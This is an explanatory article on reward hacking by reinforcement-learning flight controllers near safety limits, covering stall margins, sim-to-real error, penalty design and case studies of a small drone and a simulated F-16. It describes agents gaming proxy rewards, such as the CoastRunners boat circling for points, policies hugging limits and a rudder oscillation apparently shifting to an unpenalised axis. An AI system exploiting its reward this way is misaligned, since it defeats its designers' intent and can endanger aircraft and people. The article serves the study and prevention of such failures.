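# Reward hacking near safety limits: control agents that exploit the region just below a limit

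## Rewards, simulators and limits

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program called the agent tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward next time. Researchers have trained controllers this way for aircraft, robots and the plasma in fusion reactors. Most of the training happens in a simulator, where the agent's early failures do no physical damage.

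Many of these machines must keep some physical quantity within a limit. An agent that is rewarded for doing the task well and punished for crossing the limit can earn more reward by operating just inside it. The simulator may be wrong there, and even a small error can push the real machine over the limit. An aircraft that flies a fraction of a degree below the angle at which its wing stalls may score very well in simulation and then stall in a real gust.

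### Training in a simulator

A simulator advances in short steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as an aircraft's airspeed, attitude and rates of rotation, and returns an action, such as a deflection of the elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down). The simulator then computes the next state from its equations of motion, and a formula the designer wrote turns the result into a reward. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stop. Training takes thousands of episodes or more, during which the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher reward.

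More exactly, the algorithm tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones counting a little less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number such as 0.99. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return. What the designer wants affects J only if it is built into the rewards or the simulator's rules.

An episode can end because time runs out or by termination, when the simulator stops because some condition is met and the agent loses all later reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, explains why designers like termination. In a standard task for a simulated walking robot, the episode ends when the torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and keeps the learning signal clean. Otherwise, a robot that walks well for ten seconds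 and then thrashes on the ground would collect penalties for wasted energy, which would lower the estimated value of the good steps.

Terminating an episode penalizes the agent even when the reward formula contains no penalty. An agent that earns a steady 12 points per step with γ = 0.99 has a discounted future reward of 12/(1 − 0.99) = 1,200 points, and termination forfeits all of it. Some designers also add an explicit penalty. For example, the 2026 paper *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* describes an aircraft simulator that bounds the angle of attack between about −10 and 60 degrees and gives a reward of −1,000 when an episode hits a terminal condition. The size of that penalty was set in relation to the largest total reward the agent could earn.

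### The stall as a limit

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to The Wise Pilot, a website on flying, lift increases with this angle up to the critical angle of attack and falls beyond it. The wing is then stalled, and only a smaller angle restores the lift. A wing can stall at any airspeed, attitude or power setting, so a controller that tracks only airspeed can exceed the critical angle without any sign of it in its observations.

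A stall can lead to loss of control, which is the leading cause of fatal accidents in US general aviation and in commercial aviation worldwide, according to the *Airplane Flying Handbook* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Staying well below the critical angle of attack is therefore safer, but flying closer to it can help an aircraft turn tightly. A steep turn increases the load on the wing and requires more lift, which the aircraft can get from more speed or a larger angle of attack. A reward for turning tightly will therefore tend to rise as the aircraft approaches the stall.

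The margin is the distance between where the system operates and the limit, and it is hard to know for a wing. AviationSafetyX Wiki's *Stall (fluid dynamics)* gives a typical critical angle of about 15 degrees, but notes that it varies widely with the wing's shape, size and finish and that ice can lower it. The measured angle is also uncertain. GAJSC, a US committee on general-aviation safety, lists calibration, a contaminated wing and unheated probes among the factors that can make an angle-of-attack indicator less useful. A thin margin also leaves little time. The FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness* warns that an aircraft in a steep turn can pass very rapidly from the first indication through buffeting to a full stall.

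### Definitions of reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes reward hacking as a defect of the objective. The formula the designer wrote has an easy solution that maximises it but defeats its purpose. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. The fault would remain even with perfect learning and unlimited data. One of the causes the paper lists is Goodhart's law, where a measure that tracks the goal well under ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once it is strongly optimised. Lift fits this description well, because a small increase in angle of attack is harmless between 5 and 10 degrees but not at 14.9 degrees.

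Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into mathematics. Let R₁ be the reward that captures what the designer wants and R₂ the proxy, meaning the reward in the code, and let J₁ and J₂ be the values they assign to a policy. For a given environment and a given set of policies, the pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

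J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and the designer's intended reward are a hackable pair if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. Suppose a designer wants lift but also wants the aircraft to stay at least three degrees below a 15-degree limit, while the coded reward gives one point per degree and subtracts points only for crossing 15. In still air, the coded reward ranks a policy that holds 14.5 degrees above one that holds 12, but the designer prefers the one that holds 12.

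Unhackability is a very demanding standard. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stationary policies (those that act on the current state alone), a pair of rewards meets it only if both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same value. In one of their examples, the true reward is a smooth bell curve and the proxy is a step function. The pair is hackable, even though the step looks like a harmless simplification of the curve. A cutoff at 15 degrees is also a step function. It distinguishes 14.9 from 15.1 but not 12 from 14.9, so the choice between 12 and 14.9 depends on the task reward.

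Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, since training may never reach a policy that hacks the reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also argues that knowing a pair of reward functions is hackable is not enough to tell whether the trained policy will be beneficial, harmful or disastrous.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, a reference behaviour that people already accept. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. It seems the more useful of the two for aircraft. If the base policy is an existing autopilot,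 a learned controller that reduces the safety margin is not reward hacking if it still does better overall in the designer's judgment. It is reward hacking if the controller scores higher than the autopilot but stalls so often that the designer would rather have the autopilot back.

### A reward that omits something, and a simulator that is wrong

Two different faults can produce a high score and a bad controller. One is an omission from the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game software worked correctly, but it gave points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress round it or for finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong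 way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The other fault lies in the simulator. The reward may match exactly what the designer wants while the simulated physics differs from the real physics, which is called the sim-to-real gap. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026) describes robotic grippers trained with a constraint that allowed 2 cm of horizontal movement, which kept the force on the part below 30 newtons in simulation. The real hardware differed in structure from the simulated hardware, so policies that behaved well in simulation could still squeeze the part too hard. Without changing the simulator, the researchers tightened the constraint to 1.5 cm and 1 cm and trained for another 200,000 steps. They report that this prevented mechanical damage.

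Authors disagree on whether a simulator fault counts as reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues include both reward faults and simulator faults, and distinguish them by whether the repair is to revise the reward or fix the environment. They add that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists reward hacking and simulator bugs as separate failures with separate tests. Bista suggests looking for a loophole in the reward if the reward rises while the real measure of success gets worse, and checking whether a simple hand-written policy can reproduce the odd behaviour if it looks physically impossible. The formal definition by Skalse and colleagues compares two rewards in one fixed environment, so as written it does not cover simulator faults.

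Reward hacking in the broad sense, scoring well on the reward as written while failing what the designer wanted, covers both faults. They also tend to occur together near a limit. If the reward doesn't favor keeping a margin below the limit, the policy moves up to it, where the model may run out of data. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, the angle-of-attack limit of 25 degrees was near the largest angle reached in the flights used to build the model.

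### How much margin pays

A small calculation shows how the agent's margin below the limit depends on the simulator. The agent picks a set-point m for its angle of attack, from 0 to 20 degrees. It earns m points per step, because a larger angle gives more lift. The actual angle is normally distributed around m, with standard deviation s, because of gusts and imperfect control. The agent loses D = 100 points whenever the actual angle exceeds the limit, L = 15 degrees.

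Write k = (L − m)/s for the margin measured in standard deviations. The chance of crossing on any step is then the area of the normal curve beyond k, and the average reward per step is m minus D times that area. Raising m by a tiny amount earns one point per degree. It also raises the expected penalty, at a rate of D·φ(k)/s per degree, where φ is the normal density. The best set-point is the one at which the two rates are equal:

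φ(k) = s/D.

With s = 1, the condition is φ(k) = 0.01, so k is about 2.7 and the margin is about 2.7 degrees. The agent flies at 12.3 degrees and crosses the limit on roughly one step in 300. The equation also has a solution with negative k, beyond the limit, but it is worse than any nearby choice.

If we train the same agent with the same reward in a quiet simulator where s = 0.2, the condition becomes φ(k) = 0.002 and k rises to about 3.25. But each standard deviation is now only 0.2 degrees, so the margin shrinks to about 0.65 degrees. The policy looks even safer than before in the simulator, where it crosses the limit on about one step in 1,800. On a real aircraft with s = 1, the same margin is only 0.65 standard deviations, and the aircraft exceeds the limit on about 26% of steps.

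| Scatter in the simulator (degrees) | Penalty D | Best margin (degrees) | Steps over the limit in the simulator | Steps over the limit in real air with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.06% | 26% |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.005% | 22% |

The agent has learned the margin that pays in the simulator. It has no other source of information about how much margin is enough. In points, the set-point of 14.35 degrees earns 14.3 per step in the quiet simulator, against 12.3 for the cautious one. In real air the cautious set-point still earns about 12 and the bold one loses more than 11. (No step in this example affects the next, so one can average out the scatter and treat the simulator and the real aircraft as two reward functions of m. In that form they are a hackable pair in exactly the sense of Skalse and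 colleagues.)

The lower half of the table shows that a tenfold penalty barely helps, which may be the less expected result. It raises the quiet-simulator margin from 0.65 to 0.78 degrees, and the real aircraft still spends 22% of its steps over the limit. To get the full 2.7-degree margin with a simulator where s = 0.2, the designer would need a penalty of about 5 × 10³⁹ points. With no scatter, the best set-point is right at the limit whatever the penalty.

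Scatter in the simulator works far better, and the designer can choose it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) studies safety filters, which are components outside the policy that correct an action before it can break a limit. Its controllers for a small drone were trained with Gaussian noise added to both the dynamics and the observations, and with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy does not depend on one setting. In the example, suppose half the episodes have s = 0.2 and half have s = 1, and the agent must use one set-point for both. The best margin is then about 2.45 degrees, because nearly all the penalties come from the noisy half.

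Training with the right amount of noise does not protect an agent against other errors in the simulator, such as a wrong critical angle. If ice lowers the real critical angle from 15 to 13 degrees, the careful agent at 12.3 degrees exceeds the limit on about 24% of steps, nearly as often as the agent from the quiet simulator, even though the gusts in its training matched the real ones exactly.

### When a thin margin is a fault

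A policy that operates near a limit is not always a bad one, because some tasks require it. The FAA (2024) describes a training exercise in which students learn how an aircraft handles by flying at minimum controllable airspeed, where any further increase in angle of attack stalls it immediately. The simulator with the −1,000 penalty draws its target angles of attack from a range that extends to 40 degrees, far beyond the typical 15, because it simulates extreme manoeuvring. A designer can also specify in advance how much unsafe behaviour is acceptable, as a cost budget, and the best policy will then generally use the whole budget.

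A thin margin is a fault if the limit is uncertain, as it is for a wing that may carry ice, or if the model is wrong close to the limit, as the grippers' simulator was. It is also a fault if the designer wanted a reserve and the policy has used it up. Aviation routinely builds in such reserves. The British regulator, the CAA, tells pilots that the procedures and figures in the aircraft's handbook lead to angles of attack that will not stall it. The reward in *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* (2024), written for a simulated F-16 fighter, has a warning threshold for the same purpose, with a penalty that starts at 90% of the angle-of-attack limit.

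A particular controller is often hard to judge because nobody wrote the reserve down. Bista blames a good deal of bad research on confusing the reward, which is a training signal, with evaluation metrics and with non-negotiable constraints. If the three-degree reserve appears in none of them, an agent that flies at 14.35 degrees has met every stated requirement, and the evaluation will record a success.

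## A small fixed-wing aircraft and its angle of attack

The agent at 14.35 degrees is invented, and there seems to be no first-hand report of a trained agent that learned to hold a wing just below its critical angle. The nearest thing is a calculation by Bunge, Pavone and Kroo of how a light aircraft should pull out of a dive with the least loss of height. They used dynamic programming, which computes the best action for each state of a model and involves no trained agent. Because the objective contained only the lost height, the best policy applied the maximum lift coefficient throughout. (The lift coefficient is the lift divided by the wing's area and by the pressure of the oncoming air, which separates the effect of the angle from the effect of speed.) The aircraft flies the whole manoeuvre at its critical angle if the model's maximum is the wing's own, but keeps some reserve if they set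 it lower.

However, a learned controller with an angle-of-attack limit has flown on a real aircraft. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, Daan van Hamersveld, Ewoud Smeur and Iurii Kriachko trained a policy in simulation to steer a small propeller aircraft towards a moving point. They do not report reward hacking, but their work is relevant because their simulator does not model stalls, so the reward and the rules for ending an episode had to keep the agent away from them. They call stalling one of their main challenges and describe the designs that failed before one worked.

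### Lift without a stall

The aircraft weighs about 2.87 kg and has a wingspan of 1.7 m. To build the simulator, van Hamersveld and colleagues flew it three times and fitted aerodynamic coefficients to the recordings by least squares. With the elevator neutral, the lift coefficient in their training simulator is a straight line in the angle of attack α, measured in radians:

C_L = 0.31 + 2.90α

The drag coefficient grows with the square of the lift coefficient, C_D = 0.12 + 0.18·C_L². The table lists both coefficients at three angles of attack, along with the radius of the tightest turn the wing could produce at each angle if all its lift pointed sideways. This radius doesn't depend on speed and equals 2m/(ρSC_L), where m is the mass, ρ is the density of air at sea level and S is the wing area of 0.46 m².

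| Angle of attack | Lift coefficient | Drag coefficient | Tightest turn radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.82 | 0.24 | 12.5 m |
| 25° | 1.58 | 0.57 | 6.5 m |
| 60° | 3.35 | 2.14 | 3.0 m |

*Polynomial Chaos-Based Adaptive Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2018) describes lift as typically linear in the angle of attack at low to moderate angles, and no longer linear once the aircraft has stalled. In the simulation, lift is linear at every angle. The simulated wing produces four times as much lift at 60 degrees as at 10, although a typical real wing would have stalled at about 15 degrees.

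This matters because the reward favours quick progress towards the goal, and an aircraft that can turn in 3 metres points at its goal sooner than one that needs 12. The extra lift comes without any stall, but it also brings drag, which slows the aircraft and is the main thing in the simulated aerodynamics that discourages a high angle. The ratio of lift to drag is highest where C_L = √(0.12/0.18), or 0.816, at almost exactly 10 degrees. Van Hamersveld and colleagues later chose 10 degrees as their warning threshold, but they do not mention the match, and it may be a coincidence. Beyond that angle the aircraft trades speed for tighter turns. An agent can do this briefly if it has spare power, and every policy in the study went to full throttle at the start.

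Domain randomisation does not fix this, because varying the numbers in a formula cannot add an effect that the formula lacks. The training schedule varied the aircraft's parameters by up to 30% around their nominal values. If the lift slope was among them, it ranged from about 2.0 to 3.8 per radian, but lift still rose linearly with angle of attack. Even the lowest slope gives a lift coefficient of about 2.4 at 60 degrees, more than the nominal wing gives at 25 degrees.

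Within the range of angles that the flights covered, the straight-line fit for lift had correlation scores of 0.79 and 0.80 and slopes of 3.11 and 2.85 in the two flights that measured the angle with a wind vane. The first flight relied on the autopilot's own estimate of the angle and gave a slope of only 1.34. The errors in lift were also correlated from one moment to the next, which should not happen if the model captures everything except noise. The researchers attribute this to their simple model of the propeller's thrust. A wing beginning to stall at the top of the tested range might also cause it, though they don't discuss that possibility. They judged the fit good enough to start training.

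Van Hamersveld and colleagues could instead have modelled the stall. Clarke, Fletcher and colleagues did roughly that in *Reinforcement Learning Derived High-Alpha Aerobatic Manoeuvres for Fixed Wing Operation*. They built an aircraft model that extends to very high angles of attack and used reinforcement learning to exploit the nonlinear region for manoeuvres in tight spaces. That is the right choice if the task requires flying in that region, but Van Hamersveld and colleagues wanted to stay out of it.

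A model that includes stall data can still need a limit on angle of attack. The aerodynamic data for the GTM, a research model of a transport aircraft, cover angles up to 85 degrees. *Evaluating the Effects of Control Surfaces Failure on the GTM* (2019) nevertheless restricted the angle to 10.5 degrees. The analysis was meant to stay within the normal flight envelope, but nothing in the equations ruled out a stalled flight condition, so without the limit the optimisation algorithm could have settled on one.

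### A cutoff at 25 degrees

In their first design, van Hamersveld and colleagues ended the episode whenever the angle of attack crossed 25 degrees. They had not established where the wing stalls, but they called 25 degrees, near the top of their recorded range, a conservative limit. This limit keeps the simulator within its data, but it is much less clear that it is conservative for the wing, since a typical critical angle is about 15 degrees.

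The cutoff did not teach the agent to avoid stalls, and many episodes ended in one. The researchers do not settle on a mechanism, but ending an episode early may take too little reward from a beginner. At 50 control steps a second, an early 20-second episode has about 1,000 steps, each worth up to one point of progress before the researchers rescale the total. A competent agent that stalls in the first second loses hundreds of points, but a beginner that cannot yet fly towards anything loses almost nothing. The cutoff would therefore be weakest when the agent most needs to learn from it.

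The angle can also build up over many steps before it reaches 25 degrees, and a bare cutoff treats all of those steps alike. The learning algorithm has to trace the lost reward back to the pull on the elevator that started the increase, without any signal from the steps in between.

Flato, Harel and colleagues met a similar problem with a simulated glider in *Revealing principles of autonomous thermal soaring in windy conditions* (2024). When they rewarded an agent only for its climb rate, it crashed very early because it never learned to stabilise itself. They added a penalty for instability, which they defined as spinning through 360 degrees in pitch. The simulation stopped at that point, and the agent lost one point for each second left in the run. An agent that fails in the first seconds of a 200-second run therefore loses nearly 200 points, regardless of how much reward it has learned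 to collect. With this penalty, a second penalty for distance from the rising air, and a gradual increase in wind, their agents soared stably.

Van Hamersveld and colleagues ruled out penalising the small aircraft's angle of attack itself because a wing needs some angle to produce lift. With their coefficients, the simulated aircraft needs about 2.6 degrees in level flight at 15 m/s, and about 7.3 degrees at 21 m/s in a turn that demands three times its weight in lift. A penalty that started at zero degrees would discourage ordinary turns even when the aircraft is in no danger.

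So the penalty applied only to time steps above a threshold angle of attack. In the version that flew, the threshold was 10 degrees and the termination limit was raised to 60 degrees. An angle of 10 degrees leaves plenty of room to manoeuvre, because at 21 m/s it produces lift of about 3.6 times the aircraft's weight.

### The shape of the penalty

The penalty term depends on how far the angle has gone from the warning threshold towards the termination angle. Write

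x = (|α| − 10°)/(60° − 10°),

with x held at 0 below 10 degrees and at 1 above 60. The penalty is then

p = (e^(Kx) − 1)/(e^K − 1),

which runs from 0 to 1 as x does. The reward subtracts 2p at every step. The progress term adds at most 1 per step, so a large enough angle makes the total negative even if the aircraft is racing towards its goal.

The constant K sets the shape of the curve, and van Hamersveld and colleagues give two values for it. Their text has K = −3 beside the formula, while their table of coefficients has K = −5. The table is probably the better guide, since it lists the settings for the policy that flew. They also describe the penalty as exponential and "rising sharply to unity" at the limit, which sounds more like a positive K. The difference between −3 and −5 is moderate. A change of sign would have produced a very different reward, as the points lost per step show:

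| Angle of attack | K = −5 | K = −3 | K = +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12° | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| 15° | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 25° | 1.56 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 40° | 1.91 | 1.76 | 0.26 |
| 60° | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Angle where the loss equals 1 | 16.9° | 20.7° | 53° |

With K = +5, an agent could fly at 40 degrees, where a real wing has almost certainly stalled, and still collect close to a full point for progress while losing only about a quarter of a point to the penalty. The penalty would still look strict because its threshold, weight and maximum would be unchanged. The simulated wing keeps producing lift as the angle increases, so the penalty curve has to be steep at its start.

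The agent should exceed 10 degrees whenever the tighter turn earns more reward later than the penalty subtracts now, so the break-even angle doesn't predict the angle at which it will fly. With K = −5, holding 15 degrees for half a second subtracts about 20 points, which is the reward for 20 steps of full progress. The manoeuvre increases total reward only if it saves the equivalent of 0.4 seconds. Some turns might save that much, and the reward function doesn't rule them out.

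In the set-point example, the agent's margin depended on how often the simulator's gusts carried it over the limit. Here, the agent loses points for each degree above 10, even in still air. With K = −5, it loses about 0.2 points per step for the first degree. The designer sets this penalty directly, and it still applies if the simulator has too little scatter.

The early steepness also has a drawback. The curve flattens as the angle grows, so at 40 degrees one more degree lowers the reward by only about 0.01 points. An agent at 40 degrees therefore gains little right away by coming down to 39. It would gain a lot by returning to 10, but it has to discover that. Termination at 60 may not help either. Above 16.9 degrees, the net reward for each step is negative even at full progress (ignoring the smaller reward for keeping the goal in view), so an agent that could not recover would lose less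 by letting the angle pass 60 and ending the episode. Van Hamersveld and colleagues report no such behavior, but it is a risk to check for whenever a reward combines a per-step penalty with termination.

### How the policy flew in simulation

Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained more than 120 policies but discuss in detail only the one that succeeded in real flight. They closely examine one simulated episode of under six seconds, with a steady wind of 2 m/s, random gusts of 0.5 m/s and the aircraft's parameters varied by 15% either way. The angle of attack stayed between −10 and 10 degrees, and the airspeed between 21 and 33 m/s. They conclude that the policy had learned to fly conservatively, as they intended.

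That is good evidence about one episode. The researchers also ran another 14,256 simulated episodes with this policy and two conventional controllers, and sorted them by how they ended. When the aircraft started 150 to 200 metres from its goal, a small share of the learned policy's episodes ended in loss of control. At that distance, the policy's estimate of the goal's position could fall far outside the range seen in training, and its behaviour became erratic. Sharp changes in the goal's motion caused no loss of control. These counts don't show how close to 10 degrees, or how far past it, the policy usually flew.

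The policy flew at low angles of attack without ever receiving the angle as an observation. It gets 38 numbers per frame, including the aircraft's airspeed, attitude, rates of rotation and velocity along its own axes, from which it could work out the angle in still air. During training, the simulator computes the penalty from the exact angle, but the agent has to avoid that penalty with only imperfect information about the angle. This uncertainty should push a policy to keep a reserve, for the same reason that scatter did in the set-point example.

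A second possible explanation complicates the first. After the flight tests, the researchers found a bug in the simulator used to train the policy. Under Newton's law, acceleration in axes fixed to the ground is force divided by mass. In axes that rotate with the aircraft, the law needs an extra term, −ω × v, where ω is the rate of rotation and v is the velocity. The training code mixed the two forms, so the extra term acted as a false force against every turn. The researchers estimated that this made turning about twice as hard as it should have been.

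Suppose that "twice as hard" means twice the lift for the same turn. A turn that needs a lift coefficient of 0.6 takes 5.7 degrees in correct physics. With the bug it would have needed a coefficient of 1.2 and an angle of 17.6 degrees, past the break-even point for K = −5. The agent would then have learned to avoid turns that were in fact quite gentle. Van Hamersveld and colleagues ran the six-second episode in the corrected simulator, where the same manoeuvres need less angle. The policy's caution may therefore owe something to the bug as well as to the penalty, and no experiment in the study separates the two. (This is a reading of their numbers. They discuss the bug's effect on the success rate and leave the angle of attack out of it.)

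The researchers treat the episode as a sign of robustness because performance fell only slightly after the correction. That seems fair for the task, but for the angle-of-attack limit, the direction of the error was also lucky. A bug that made turning twice as easy would have taught the agent that a hard turn needs only a small angle, and the agent would not have encountered the larger angle it really needed until it flew the aircraft.

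### An oscillating rudder

The stricter penalty kept the aircraft at low angles of attack, but the control surfaces kept oscillating. Earlier policies, trained with looser penalties, drove the elevator back and forth continuously, up to its limits. In the final policy the elevator swings only slightly, but the rudder, which turns the nose left and right, now oscillates aggressively, and the aircraft visibly yaws from side to side even with its wings level.

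Van Hamersveld and colleagues tried hard to find out why. They had noticed that the size of the swings tracked the policy's estimate of its distance from the goal. When they fed it a false distance, the swings grew or shrank to match, whatever the true distance was. They then worked through several explanations:

- The aircraft might be looking at its goal from different angles to judge distance better. They gave it an ideal camera, which cut the position error almost to zero, and the oscillation did not change.
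- The yawing might sweep the camera across a wider area and help it find the goal again after losing sight of it. Recovery seemed not to depend on the oscillation.
- Flying partly sideways might serve as an airbrake, so that the aircraft could slow down without reducing throttle. Airspeeds were about the same with and without the oscillation.
- The habit might be left over from the bug, which made banked turns artificially hard. If so, taking away the rudder should have hurt more in the faulty simulator than in the corrected one. It hurt less.

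They also replaced the policy's rudder commands with commands from a conventional damper, which holds the nose in line with the airflow. The success rate did not fall significantly, so the aircraft could do its job without the swings. The researchers supposed that the swings must be improving some part of the reward, but they could not confirm it.

The reward penalises the angle of attack but has no direct penalty on sideslip, the corresponding horizontal angle between the nose and the oncoming air. Swinging the elevator hard enough now takes the angle of attack past 10 degrees and triggers the penalty, while swinging the rudder produces sideslip. The behaviour seems to have moved from an axis with a penalty on its angle to one without. Van Hamersveld and colleagues do not draw this inference, and they do not report training a policy with a sideslip penalty to see if the rudder settles down.

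The reward did discourage yawing a little, because it subtracts points for fast rotation about any axis and for abrupt changes in any command. But both penalties are small for this kind of motion. If the rudder sweeps smoothly from one extreme to the other and back once a second, the penalty for abrupt changes is less than a thousandth of a point per step, because each change is tiny. At five sweeps a second, it is still only about 0.02. A yaw rate that peaks at 57 degrees per second, which would be violent for a passenger, loses an average of about 0.09 points per step. These losses are small next to a full point for progress, which explains why the reward did not remove the oscillation. It doesn't explain what the agent gained from it. Perhaps the agent gained nothing, and the penalties were too small for it to unlearn the habit.

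Results from other flight controllers fit the idea that the missing penalty determines which oscillation appears. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how the commanded rate of rotation changed when the researchers removed penalty terms one at a time. Without the penalty on its magnitude, the command made large, fast swings. The swings were large but slow without the penalty on acceleration, and small but fast without the penalty on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

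Other fixed-wing rewards include terms that address these two gaps. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one penalty that grows as a control surface nears the end of its travel and another for rapid changes. The first would penalise an elevator that stayed at its limits even if it moved smoothly. *Deep deterministic policy gradient with symmetric data augmentation for lateral attitude tracking* (2024) uses a reward that promotes a steady sideslip angle along with the desired bank, and reports that penalising rotation rates reduced the size of the oscillations. The small aircraft's reward already penalised rotation rates, so a sideslip term is the more obvious addition to try. It might stop the oscillation, or the oscillation might appear somewhere else again.

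### The policy in real flight

Earlier learned controllers had already moved from simulators to real fixed-wing aircraft. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to hold a commanded roll and pitch, flew it on a small flying-wing aircraft and found it comparable to a standard autopilot. They considered it crucial for the transfer to simulate a realistic delay between command and movement and to vary the simulated dynamics. Their policy received the angle of attack as an observation, but their reward formula had no term for it.

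Van Hamersveld and colleagues also had a timing problem. In their early flight tests, the policy received data 10 to 20 times a second, but it had trained with data arriving 40 to 50 times a second. Matching the two rates was one of the key steps. After that, the aircraft passed through a fixed virtual point in five of six runs, according to the onboard video, and came within 3 metres of a moving virtual point in four of eight. It flew much as it had in simulation, mostly at full throttle and with the same swinging rudder.

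The skill clearly transferred to the real aircraft, but it is harder to tell whether the margin below the critical angle did. The researchers mention no stall in any of these flights, but they give no record of the angle of attack, so nobody can compare the 10 degrees of the simulated episode with the real wing's angle. Gusts are the main worry. At 21 m/s, an upward gust of 0.5 m/s, the size used in that episode, raises the angle by about 1.4 degrees, and a gust of 2 m/s raises it by more than 5. The stronger gust would put an aircraft already at 10 degrees at the typical critical angle, and there would be no angle-of-attack reading to show it.

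The policy was also never trained on what to do after reaching its goal. In the simulator, the episode ended there, so no reward or penalty applied to the seconds that followed. In the air, the policy kept running after the aircraft passed the virtual point, and it tried to bring the point back into view with what the researchers call an aggressive manoeuvre, visible in three of the six runs. One would expect the angle of attack to be highest in a sudden hard turn like this. On a later flight the aircraft banked to 130 degrees, well past vertical. The vane that measured the angle of attack in two of the identification flights would have shown how much of the margin these turns used.

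## Protecting the flight envelope of a simulated F-16

The policy on the small aircraft had a steering task, with the angle-of-attack limit as a side condition. In *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection*, Akin Çatak and four colleagues gave an agent the job of enforcing the limits. A pilot flies a simulated F-16 fighter, and the agent intervenes when the pilot's commands would take the aircraft past a limit. The agent also has to follow those commands as closely as it can, which gives it an incentive to let the aircraft get close to a limit.

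### The envelope and its classical protection

The flight envelope is the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. Its edges are limits on quantities such as airspeed, bank angle, angle of attack and load factor. The load factor is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight, and pilots quote it in g. It is 1 g in straight and level flight and 1/cos φ in a level turn with bank angle φ, which gives 2 g at 60 degrees and nearly 4 g at 75. A high load factor can damage the aircraft or make the pilot lose consciousness.

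According to Antonakis and Kraïem (2026), in *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, engineers in industry usually analyse test data, choose these limits by hand and then tune a protection law for each one. Antonakis and Kraïem call the process laborious and expensive, especially for unusual aircraft.

Çatak and colleagues built a classical protection law as their baseline. Altunkaya, Erol and colleagues (2024), in *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection*, explain the parts of such a law. It begins by clamping the pilot's pitch-rate command to the allowed range. It then converts the load-factor limit into an angle of attack:

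α_n = W·n_max/(q̄·S·C)

Here W is the aircraft's weight, n_max the highest allowed load factor, q̄ the pressure of the oncoming air, S the wing area and C the rate at which the force coefficient grows with the angle of attack. The pressure grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed cuts α_n to a quarter. If the angle-of-attack limit is 25 degrees and α_n is 40 degrees at some low speed, the law uses 25 degrees. At twice that speed, α_n is 10 degrees, so the law uses 10.

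The law then expresses the current angle as a percentage of the stricter limit. As the percentage rises, it fades out the pilot's command and adds a pitch rate that pushes the nose back. A final term damps the motion so the nose does not bob up and down.

### What the agent controls

The agent supplies the restorative pitch rate, from −20 to 30 degrees per second. An existing control law turns the rate commands into movements of the tail and other surfaces. The agent observes seven quantities, including the load factor, the pitch rate and the angle of attack. The small aircraft's policy did not receive the angle of attack.

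The simulator also suits the problem better, because its aerodynamic tables come from a NASA study of a fighter in and beyond the stall. However, Altunkaya, Erol and colleagues, who use the same tables, note that the wind-tunnel tests only went up to Mach 0.6. Every training episode starts at that speed, the highest the tests covered.

Each episode lasts 10 seconds and starts in level flight at 500 metres, with a randomly chosen pitch command that stays constant. Çatak and colleagues mention no gusts, sensor errors or changes to the aircraft between episodes. They stopped training once the average reward over 150 episodes reached a chosen value.

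### The reward, term by term

The reward at each step is the sum of six terms. The designer multiplies four of them by weights: W_t for tracking, W_a for angle of attack, W_n for load factor and W_q for pitch rate. The survival reward and the terminal penalty enter the sum unweighted. The terms are:

- **Survival, r_s.** The agent receives 0.1 points at every step.
- **Tracking, r_t.** This is ((|q| − |q_cmd|)/(|q_cmd| + ε))², where q is the actual pitch rate, q_cmd is the pilot's command and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.
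- **Angle of attack, r_a.** This is zero below 90% of the limit. Above that it is −((|α| − 0.9α_max)/(0.9α_max))².
- **Load factor and pitch rate, r_n and r_q.** Each is zero up to its limit and then minus the square of the fractional excess, so 10% over the limit gives −0.01.
- **Terminal penalty, r_p.** The agent loses 400 points if at least two of the three limited quantities stay beyond their limits for 2 seconds, and 600 if any one exceeds its limit by 50%. Either event ends the episode.

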